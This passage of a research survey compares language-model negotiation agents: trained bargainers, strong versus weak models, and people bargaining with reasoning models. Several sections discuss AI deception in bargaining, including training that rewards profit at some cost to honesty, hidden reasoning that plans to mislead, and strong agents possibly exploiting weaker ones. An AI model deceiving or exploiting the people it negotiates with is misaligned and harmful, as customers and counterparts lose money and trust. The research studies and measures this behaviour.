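The trained seller also made 99.5% of its deals with the richest buyer, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the seller's skill at probing for hidden budgets, but a simpler strategy could produce the same result. The richest buyer could always pay the full list price, while the next richest could pay at most 80% of it. A seller that accepts only offers above 80% will sell only to the richest buyer, even if it can't tell the buyers apart.

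The seller held out this way for the stroller organizer mentioned earlier, which had a list price of $34.99. The seller told the richest buyer, "I cannot accept less than list price," and later sold it to that buyer for $32.50.

With five buyers whose budgets no longer fell into clear tiers, the share of deals with the richest buyer dropped to 71%. The seller's average reward was still 0.540, but GPT-5.1's rose to 0.400, so the seller's lead was much smaller. The seller captured 77% of the gap between cost and list price in its deals, compared with 42% for GPT-5.1, but it closed 71% of its negotiations, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1. The buyers were other versions of the same trained model, so the test doesn't show how well the seller would do against an unrelated one.

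### When the reward favors closing a deal

Training a model for profit doesn't always make it a tougher bargainer. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) compared five untrained models, then trained two small ones and got a very different result than Liu and colleagues did.

The comparison covered 15,000 negotiations. Every model played both roles against every other model and against itself. In a third of the scenarios, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the right result was no deal. The table covers the other scenarios.

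| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as buyer | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% |

The fifth model, DeepSeek-V3, took 35.1% as buyer and 49.6% as seller. The two models that took the most, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are reasoning models. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also reasons by default, and it was the weakest buyer. The models also differ in ways other than reasoning, so the ranking is only weak evidence that reasoning helps.

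As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than they did, which may explain how it got both high prices and a high deal rate.

The scenarios with no good deal give clearer evidence of exploitation. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations when o3 was the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Their averages across all five buyers were 2.3% and 1.9%, exactly one fifth of those figures, so neither sold at a loss to any of the other four buyers. o3 also never sold at a loss when it played against itself. So these losses depended both on a weaker seller and on something o3 did as a buyer.

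Bergemann and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played both sides. They then trained with GRPO, negotiating against GPT-4.1.

Imitation made the models hold out for more. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share as a buyer rose from 22.4% to 40.8% after imitation, then fell to 20.4% after reinforcement learning. The larger model's deal rate as a seller fell from 97.3% to 49.3% after imitation, then recovered to 99.0%.

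Holding out lowered that seller's average share of the surplus. Before training, it closed deals in 97.3% of negotiations and took 39.4% of the surplus in each, an average of about 38% across all negotiations. After imitation, even the highest share per deal reported for sellers in any price range, 68%, would give it an average of only about 34%. Reinforcement learning raised the average to about 40%, so closing more deals more than made up for taking a smaller share of each. That reasoning doesn't justify the smaller share taken by the smaller model's buyer, because imitation had raised both its share and its deal rate.

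Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to their reward. The part based on surplus gave zero both for walking away and for accepting a losing deal, so it didn't discourage losses. When no good deal existed, the smaller model's rate of selling to GPT-4.1 at a loss fell from 4% to 0.5% after imitation and returned to 4% after reinforcement learning. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points in the full reward came from correct formatting and consistent offers, which may also have weakened the incentive to seek a better price. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' −1 penalty almost eliminated offers above the buyer's budget.

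### Training across several issues

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to act as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. They trained the sellers against GPT models, then tested them against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra as buyers. A seller scored 0 for its worst possible contract, 1 for its best and −0.3 for failing to agree, so even the worst deal scored higher than no deal.

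The gains were much smaller than those in the price negotiations. When all the models were trained with the same settings, scores rose by 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.078 for the largest. Tripling the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, raised the second-smallest model's gain from 0.023 to 0.089. Researchers who tried only the lower rate could wrongly conclude that small models can't learn to negotiate.

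At the higher rate, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.601 as a seller, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.504 for GPT-5.6-Terra. Its score before training was 0.525, already higher than both, so training alone doesn't explain its lead.

As in the price negotiations, the trained models made bolder first offers. The untrained models proposed specific terms in at most 26% of their opening messages, while the two largest trained models did so in 77% and nearly 100%. Their first proposals would have scored about 0.75 if the buyer had accepted them. The final deals scored about 0.13 less.

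The skill didn't always carry over to new opponents or new kinds of sale. One small model trained at ten times the original rate gained mainly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is from the same family as the buyers it had practiced with. In used-car sales, which Tabacof and Joglekar had left out of the training, only two of eight trained models clearly improved.

### Lessons for general reasoning models

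General reasoning models learn through similar methods, but they are usually rewarded for correct answers in mathematics or programming. A model can solve these problems without taking anything from anyone, so the reward doesn't directly encourage it to bargain hard or lie about its limit. GPT-5.4's results fit this explanation. Even with high reasoning effort, it took about half as much of each deal as the much smaller Qwen model trained to bargain.

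General reasoning models can be hard bargainers too. The o3 model pushed for high prices even though the researchers hadn't trained it to bargain, but its original training may have included competitive tasks. Li and Shirado suspected that such tasks made reasoning models more selfish in their games. A direct test would be to train one model only on mathematics and compare how it bargains before and after.

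The results of Miceli-Barone and colleagues give good reason to expect harder bargaining and some loss of honesty if developers reward profit in sales or purchasing tasks. The effect of reasoning is less clear. GRPO would also reinforce the private reasoning that came before a profitable deal, including any plan to mislead the other side. A model that reasons might learn to deceive more effectively, or it might find an honest way to get the same price. Repeating the experiment with Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode on would help show which happens.

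### Rewarding honesty or fairness

All the bargaining agents above learned from rewards based on their own gains. The group of four negotiations from the start of this section shows how other rewards would change what a buyer learns. Suppose the $34 deal involved a false claim and the other negotiations were honest.

| Outcome | Own share | Total surplus achieved | Product of both shares | Own share, minus 0.5 for a false claim |
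|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $34, false claim | 0.80 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Deal at $40 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Deal at $46 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding total surplus would teach the buyer to close deals but not to seek a low price, so it could end up paying almost its whole budget. This reward makes more sense in negotiations over several issues, where good trades can increase the total. Rewarding the product of both sides' shares favors an even split, as in Nash's solution, but doesn't discourage lying. The honesty penalty must be larger than 0.3 to make the $40 deal the best one. With a smaller penalty, lying would still earn a higher reward.

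In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested training with a penalty for deception. In one of their dialogue tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. They measured deception by how far the buyer's beliefs about the house were from the truth after each of the seller's messages, so a true but misleading statement can count as deceptive. This measure agreed with human judgments better than the alternatives they tested.

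The training reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. This is encouraging, but some of the reduction may come from other differences between the models. The figure also doesn't show how much profit a bargainer would give up by being more honest.

Using this measure to penalize false beliefs about price limits could also discourage ordinary haggling. If a seller opens at $220, the buyer may wrongly conclude that the seller can't go much lower, even though the seller hasn't lied. Penalizing only false statements would avoid this problem, but the training would need a reliable way to detect them, and the language models that counted lies in PieArena agreed only weakly with one another.

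## Do stronger models take advantage of weaker ones?

Liu and colleagues deliberately paired a trained buyer with an untrained copy of the same model, and the buyer took 84% of the surplus. Unplanned mismatches will become common as more people let agents trade for them, because some will use the best model available and others a small, cheap one. In most experiments the weaker model gets worse terms, but it is harder to tell why.

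### Two ways to gain from a weak opponent

Suppose a seller would take $200 for a camera and a buyer would pay up to $300. One seller starts at $290 and cuts the price by $20 after each refusal, whoever the buyer is. A patient buyer waits for the fourth price, $230, while an impatient one accepts the second, $270. Another seller follows the same schedule until the buyer seems eager, then stops cutting the price.

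| Seller | Price for patient buyer | Seller's share | Price for impatient buyer | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed schedule | $230 | 30% | $270 | 70% |
| Stops cutting when the buyer seems eager | $230 | 30% | $290 | 90% |

Both sellers exploit the impatient buyer in the sense used here, but only the one that stops cutting its price has adapted to the buyer's weakness. An adaptive model could seem moderate in tests against strong opponents and then press much harder against a customer's small model. We can't tell the two kinds of seller apart from final prices, because both do better against the impatient buyer.

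### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents traded real possessions for 69 Anthropic employees during one week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without human help.

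Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The real market was one of the two that used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods. Participants learned which market was real only after they had answered a survey.

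| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The price estimates compare sales of the same item in different markets. The effects are large relative to the median price of $12, though a few expensive items may account for much of them. They are about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. Anthropic also looked at 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average, or about $160 in total. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold them for $35 and $38. If both are among the 44 items, their price differences make up more than a third of the total.

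Neither sale seems to show a strong model recognizing a weak one. Opus first asked $60 for the ruby and several interested buyers bid it up, while Haiku asked $40 and a buyer talked it down. The first asking prices therefore already accounted for most of the gap. In the published transcript of a $65 sale of the bike, both agents were Opus. The buyer said it could spend up to $100, but the seller suggested only about $75, and they settled between that and the buyer's offer of $55.

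The averages for different pairings look more like exploitation. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. But these averages cover different items, so Haiku agents may have bought more expensive things. The regression that accounts for differences between items has one effect for the seller's model and one for the buyer's, but no separate effect for strong sellers meeting weak buyers. Anthropic also warns that it did not assign the deals at random, so its estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

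Random assignment makes it likely that the choice of model caused the difference in results, but reasoning may not be the cause, because Opus and Haiku differ in size and training.

### What the participants noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06, close to the midpoint of 4. Unfair deals could still produce these averages. If the two ends of the scale mean unfair to the buyer and unfair to the seller, an Opus agent that overcharges as a seller and underpays as a buyer will still average about 4.

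Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred the same model's results. Even if two thirds of people preferred Opus, a survey of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

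People with Haiku didn't clearly notice that they had done worse, even though they saw the results of all four markets. However, the survey is too small to show that they were unable to notice.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers were not clearly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the advantage shrank to about $1 and could be due to chance. But a high asking price may be part of bargaining aggressively, so this adjustment could hide some of the benefit.

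The participants were also volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues. One asked his agent to come across as nice and "not a haggler". Strangers with more at stake might give their agents very different instructions.

### Strong and weak shopping agents

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) had nine models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides had the retail price, but only the seller had the wholesale cost. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, with five different budgets for the buyer.

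The researchers paired DeepSeek-R1 with three older or smaller models to measure the cost of a weak agent. The table shows discounts from the retail price in 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

| Model paired with R1 | Discount it got as buyer | Discount it gave as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 6.1% |

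The R1 seller gave GPT-3.5, the weaker model, half the discount it gave a strong buyer. GPT-3.5 lost far more as a seller than as a buyer, giving R1 almost three times the discount that an R1 seller did.

In dollars, weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than R1 did, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. The sample includes real estate, so a few expensive properties dominate these averages. The researchers describe the sellers' losses as lost profit, but the figures are for sale prices, and the percentage loss of profit would be larger. If a product costs the seller $80, selling it for $86 instead of $100 lowers the price by 14% but the profit by 70%.

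R1 is a reasoning model and the three weak models are not, but the weak models are also older or much smaller. Size alone made a difference among six non-reasoning Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, where the larger ones got better prices in both roles. GPT-4.1, which is also not a reasoning model, earned the largest total profit as a seller, about 13 times GPT-3.5's, compared with 12 times for R1. The reasoning model o3 got the best prices but closed fewer deals than average.

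When GPT-3.5 was the seller, it gave weak buyers nearly as large a discount as the strongest ones, which suggests that R1 didn't need to adapt to GPT-3.5 to get such a large discount. The best and worst of the nine buyers got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its discount varied by 14.9 points depending on the seller. A merchant with a weak agent therefore loses money to almost any buyer, while a shopper with a weak agent loses most when the merchant's agent is strong.

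### Broken budgets and overpayment

Some of the losses had little to do with the other side's skill. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget at a rate of 11.8% and GPT-3.5 at 6.3%. Reasoning models did not consistently have lower rates. R1's was 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for its sibling V3, and o3's was 2.7%, compared with 2.2% for GPT-4.1. These comparisons between different models are weaker evidence than comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, in which reasoning reduced such violations every time.

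One of the five budgets was 20% below the seller's cost, so the right result was no deal. Sales below cost were most common at this budget, where Qwen2.5-7B's rate reached almost 18.5%.

Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. When Zhu, Sun and colleagues read a sample of these negotiations, they found that sellers often asked about the budget early. Many buyers revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Sellers then set their prices close to that figure, even when it was above the listed price, and the buyers accepted.

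This is the study's best evidence of a seller adapting to a weakness. The seller asks a question, gets a useful answer and raises its price. But it could be asking every buyer the same question and gaining only from those that answer. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way. Showing that strong sellers target weak buyers would require evidence that they ask weak buyers more often or use their answers more aggressively.

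Buyers with larger budgets also got discounts that were up to 9 percentage points smaller. The researchers think these buyers settled too early, but part of the difference arises because a buyer with a budget below the retail price can't make a permitted purchase without a discount. Comparing only budgets at or above the retail price would better measure how much effort the buyers made.

### Which frontier models dominated

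Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, paired six newer models in three games. In the buyer–seller game, the seller's limit was 40 and the buyer's was 60. Every model played 20 games in each role against each of the six models, including itself. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles.

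In the second game, a version of the ultimatum game with several rounds of offers, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 83.35 on average as proposer against GPT-4.1 mini. Players divide 100 in the original version of this game, so GPT-4.1 mini probably got about 17. We can't tell from this average whether it would have accepted such an offer from any proposer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also did best as the first player in the third game, where two players exchange resources. But the score counts only how many items each player gains, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Players were told to "maximize their total resources", which a player could reasonably take to mean getting a better mix. A player that gave up eight of one item for five of another would lose three points even if the trade improved its mix. This makes the third game weaker evidence of exploitation than the other two.

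General ability did not reliably predict which model won. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have similar scores on general benchmarks, according to Ríos and colleagues, but bargained very differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit the idea that reasoning helps, since it reasons by default, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also reasons by default and did not beat its opponents in both roles. With only six models, a modest relationship between ability and winning would be hard to detect. Liang and Xu likewise found that a model's developer could matter more than its capability.

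### How much the first offer decides

If final prices mostly follow the first offer, a model that always opens with an aggressive offer will beat one that opens with a modest offer, without learning anything about it. Ríos and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 games against a copy of itself, with seller limits between 20 and 40 and buyer limits between 60 and 80. They measured each first offer and final price by its position between the two limits. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 when both measures put the games in the same order, was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

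These correlations probably overstate the effect of the first offer. Suppose the seller always opens at 50 and sells at 45. If the seller's limit is 20 and the buyer's is 60, the two prices are 75% and 63% of the way from the seller's limit to the buyer's. If the limits are 40 and 80, they are 25% and 13% of the way. The two percentages rise and fall together even though neither price has changed. This matters here because the sellers tended to open at round numbers such as 50, whatever their costs.

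A better test is to vary the opening offer deliberately. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) did this with a camera that the seller first priced at either $550 or $520. The higher opening price generally led to a higher final price, so the first offer seems to matter. The paper also describes a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and went back to $480 before agreeing. A seller could gain from such an erratic buyer just by holding its price.

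### The person who instructs the agent

A strong agent's advantage may also come from the person who wrote its instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) by having people write instructions for agents that negotiated over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find a similar car for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Each person wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus based on the surplus their agents won.

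Although all the participants had the same goal, their agents' outcomes varied at least as much as outcomes did when people negotiated for themselves. Measured personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation between agents, and the text of the instructions explained 63%. These figures can't simply be added, because a person's characteristics also affect what they write. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk by Imas with the same title as the paper, adds that the gender gap found in negotiations between people reversed when agents negotiated.

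Imas and colleagues also found that better models made little difference, whereas in Project Deal the model mattered and aggressive instructions did not. These results are compatible because participants in the car experiment wrote and tested detailed strategies for money, while those in Project Deal only gave a short interview. Anthropic also measured only whether the instructions were aggressive, and good instructions contain much more than that. In the large competition from *Advancing AI Negotiations*, dominant agents did claim more value.

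Users can affect their agents' results even after writing the instructions. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents built on eight models generally earned more in ultimatum games and price haggling when their user was present. In two games about dividing objects, the user's presence made no clear difference on average. A study that gives every agent the same instructions and no user can isolate the effect of the model, but it therefore can't predict how large the gaps will be among real customers.

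### Adapting to weakness or following one plan

To adapt to its counterpart, the stronger model has to identify something useful about it, then use that to get better terms. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models did much better at the first step than the second. Copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, and in some conditions one or both sides received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

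The researchers scored each deal from 0, a party's walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. In their reasoning, informed models identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, but then conceded on them without getting enough in return. Requiring both sides to name something to demand for each concession did not make the deals more efficient.

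This makes deliberate exploitation of weak opponents seem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the two sides were equally strong and the list described preferences, not weaknesses such as impatience or poor arithmetic. A model might find it easier to exploit a buyer that accepts too early than to work out a trade across ten terms.

In Bergemann and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss only when the buyer was o3, so weak opponents alone can't explain o3's results. But o3 may have used the same tactics against every seller and succeeded only against these two.

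To tell whether a stronger model takes advantage of a weaker one, researchers need to look at its individual offers, not just its average share. They could record its offers to a strong buyer and have a simple program repeat them to a weak one. If the program earns nearly as much from the weak buyer as the live model does, the weak buyer's poor responses explain the gain. If the live model earns much more, it is probably adapting to the weak buyer. The program would need a fixed rule for accepting offers, since the weak buyer's replies would differ from those in the recording.

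A scripted counterpart allows a more precise test. *TERMS-Bench* already includes six kinds of counterpart, which differ in how strongly their prices respond to the model's offers and in how well their wording reflects their attitude. Researchers could add two buyers that make the same offers at the same times, but have one also make arithmetic mistakes in its messages or mention that it is in a hurry. A seller with a fixed plan based only on prices would treat both buyers alike, so a seller that held out for more from the buyer that seemed weak would be adapting to the weakness. Testing the same model as the seller with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning makes this more likely.

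## How do people fare against reasoning models?

People will often negotiate with reasoning models, as customers or suppliers. They may reject offers that another model would accept, and they may care about who gains from what they give up. Few experiments have paired people with reasoning models, so part of the evidence comes from people and models that played the same game separately.

### Business students against GPT-5

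At the end of their negotiation courses, business students bargained with GPT-5, which reasons by default, in two PieArena scenarios. In Main Street they negotiated the price of a property, and in Hire Talent they negotiated a job offer with several issues. Zhu and colleagues offered the students course credit, individual feedback and a chance to win money in a lottery.

| | Main Street | Hire Talent |
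|---|---|---|
| Students' average share of the surplus | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| Sessions analyzed | 68 | 40 |
| Students' role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| GPT-5's planning modules | On in half of the sessions | Always on |
| Preparation | Negotiation course | Negotiation course, then coaching on multi-issue deals |

When negotiating price, GPT-5 took significantly more than the students, both with and without modules that make it track the talks and plan in private. In the hiring negotiation, the students' small lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

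The sessions differ in too many ways to conclude that people can match the model once there are several issues. The students had just been coached on trading concessions when they negotiated the job offer, and they did so as a take-home assignment instead of in class. GPT-5 also had its modules in every hiring session, though this probably matters less, since adding them on Main Street made no clear difference.

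The fixed roles are a bigger problem, because GPT-5 always bought and the students always sold. In PieArena's negotiation over a contractor's price, the role alone gave one of two equally skilled models about 62% of the surplus. An advantage of that size for the buyer on Main Street would account for GPT-5's whole lead. If the seller had the advantage, GPT-5 bargained even better than its 60% suggests. Having GPT-5 sell to some of the students would have separated the effect of the role from that of skill. GPT-5 did rank first of 13 models at haggling over a price, so skill probably explains part of its lead.

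The hiring result is too imprecise to show that the two sides negotiated equally well. When models played each other in this scenario, their shares typically differed from the average by about 28 points. If the students' shares varied as much, 40 sessions would give a margin of error of roughly 9 points, so their true average could be anywhere from 45% to 62%. The share also doesn't show how much the students earned.

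No published experiment seems to have had people face the same model with its reasoning on and off. GPT-5's sessions with and without the modules come closest, but the model was reasoning in both. The students were unusually well prepared, and customers who have never taken a negotiation course might do worse.

### What people offer a machine

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people at the University of Osaka play ten rounds of a bargaining game. A third of them played each other and the rest played GPT-5.4. The researchers did not set the model's reasoning effort, so it is unclear how much it reasoned, if at all.

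Two players divide 100 points. The first player makes an offer, and if the second refuses it, the second makes a counteroffer. If the first player refuses that, she makes a final offer, and both get nothing if the second player refuses it. After each refusal, the points are worth 60% of their previous value to the first player and 40% to the second.

We can find the textbook solution by working backward. In the last stage, the first player could keep all 100 points. Waiting for that stage costs her 40%, so one stage earlier she would accept 60, which leaves 40 for the second player. Those 40 points are worth only 16 to him at the start, because waiting costs him 60%. A selfish first player should therefore open by offering 16, and a selfish second player should accept.

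Hardly anyone did this. In the table, an unequal offer gives the responder less than 50 points. The last column is our average of people's earnings in the two roles.

| Counterpart | People's average first offer | Equal splits, out of 130 offers | Unequal first offers that people accepted | People's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 27 | 85.3% | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.2 | 9 | 86.0% | 46.5 |
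| GPT-5.4, with earnings that might go to a person | 38.3 | 11 | 97.6% | 47.9 |

People offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points less than they offered each other, and far fewer proposed an equal split. Their offers hardly changed when the model's earnings might go to another participant. Dvorak and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Fu and colleagues review, also found that people offer less when a language model decides for the responder.

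GPT-5.4 didn't exploit these people in any obvious way. They earned slightly more against it than against each other, partly because fewer talks failed. When the model moved first, it offered 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds, keeping 60 if the person accepted. People who moved first against it kept about 62% of what the two sides earned, so they used the first move at least as well as the model did.

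GPT-5.4 may have offered more than it needed to. An offer of 40 that people accept 86% of the time is worth about 52 points to the model on average, ignoring anything it could earn after a refusal. An offer of 30 would be worth more if people accepted it at least 74% of the time. We can't tell whether they would, because GPT-5.4 almost never offered less than 40.

As a responder, GPT-5.4 refused about 18% of the unequal offers it received, and it nearly always ended up with fewer points as a result. Its counteroffers gave the person 58 or 59 points on average, which left about 41 for the model, worth less than 17 after the delay. The people who refused GPT-5.4's offers also gave up points. In people this looks like a dislike of unfairness, but the model may simply have misjudged how much the delay would reduce its share.

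### What people accept from a machine

People accepted unequal offers from GPT-5.4 about as often as from other people. The comparison is imperfect because human offers varied, while almost all of the model's were 40. The experiment also doesn't show how people would respond if a machine offered them 10 or 20.

Changing who received the model's earnings had the largest effect. In the last condition, each participant had an even chance of being paid what GPT-5.4 had earned against someone else. Refusing the model's offer could therefore take money from another participant, and refusals fell from 14% to about 2%. Real bargaining agents nearly always act for someone, so this condition may be closer to ordinary commerce. But the beneficiary here was a fellow participant, and customers may care less about a company's profits.

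By the last five rounds, people were more willing to accept unequal offers from GPT-5.4 than from each other. Those who had played the model also reported less anger and disappointment afterwards. If people get less angry at machines, a company could eventually offer them less through a model than through a salesperson.

Fu and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments shows mixed results on how readily people accept AI opponents and their offers. Before ChatGPT, Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI even when the choice cost them money. In a repeated ultimatum game, Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. Ozkes and colleagues (2024) found little overall difference in a single-round game, though people behaved differently when a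 person benefited from the algorithm's earnings. Whether a person benefits may explain some of the variation in results, but the games and the machines also differed.

People can also give an offer more weight because it comes from a machine. Shen and Jin (2024) described negotiations to consumers, who adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm had made the offer because they believed the algorithm was better informed. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds. An aggressive opening price from a reasoning model could therefore influence some customers more than the same price from a person, although nobody has tested this by switching a model's reasoning on and off.

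### Supply contracts and procurement

Chen and Huang (2026) had people play retailers who negotiated a wholesale price and a quantity with language models acting as suppliers. Fu and colleagues report that the results in most conditions resembled those of negotiations between two people. The models got higher prices and more of the surplus when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

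That retailer has to value an order under uncertain demand. Weaker models made costly mistakes when doing this in Liang and Xu's supply game, and people may too. Free conversation might help by letting a retailer explain the risk and ask for a lower price. Both explanations are guesses, and comparing people with models can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The results also depend on how the company instructs its model. *Brave new procurement deals* reports three experiments, two with business undergraduates and one with professional negotiators, in which people played suppliers and a custom ChatGPT-based chatbot played the buyer. The chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner, when it took a competitive approach. But suppliers trusted it more, were happier with the outcome and were more eager to deal with it again when it took a collaborative one.

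These suppliers reacted to the chatbot's manner. A pleasant model that takes a large share might be harder to spot, since participants in Project Deal didn't clearly notice when a weaker agent had cost them money.

Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Talking Terms*, studied similar supply contracts, but people and models did not negotiate with each other. The models were in groups of three suppliers and three retailers, according to *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, an account of the research on the site of Mecalux, a logistics company. The researchers compared the models' prices, quantities and profits with human results that Davis and Hyndman published in 2021.

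*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) reports that the models generally behaved much like people but were more likely to reach a deal. Vaccaro and Curhan add that this could make supply chains more efficient but also more unequal. Both could happen because a party that rarely walks away saves deals that would otherwise fail but gives up its main defense against bad terms.

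### The same game, played separately

Older models without reasoning also settled quickly. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three, then gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same starting positions. Players had different private values for the colors, so everyone could gain by trading. In the three-color version, people achieved 59% of the possible surplus and GPT-4o 62%.

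People and GPT-4o traded chips in different ways. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, and others often refused. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, and other copies of the model usually accepted. A person trading with GPT-4o might have profited from these offers, but no group included both people and models.

Qian and colleagues also tried a version in which the model drafted several proposals and chose one, but this didn't substantially improve either model's results. They tested two reasoning models as well, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and neither could reliably propose valid trades. All of these models are now old, so the experiment is more useful as a baseline than as a guide to current ones.

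*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for o4-mini, the only reasoning model in the study, in a negotiation over a house. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer would pay at most $235,000 and the seller would accept no less than $225,000. Each model played 100 negotiations against a copy of itself. The human results came from an earlier experiment in which people negotiated with each other.

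To describe concessions, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The number d is the middle of the curve, b is half the distance the offers travel, a sets how sharply they move and c sets when. The fast part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. If the talks last T turns, the rigidity score is

1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T).

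A buyer with a score of 0.64 makes most of her concessions during about a third of a negotiation and holds fairly steady for the rest. A score near zero means she concedes throughout. The table covers negotiations in ordinary language.

| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of the surplus | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
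| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 35% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.22 | 0.74 |

People settled on prices in the middle, while all four models reached prices that favored the buyer. The model buyers were less rigid than the sellers, so their success more likely came from sellers revealing their limits early, which several of the models did against instructions, than from stubbornness. o4-mini, a reasoning model, came no closer to the human result than GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest non-reasoning model. Prices hardly changed when the two sides could exchange only numbers.

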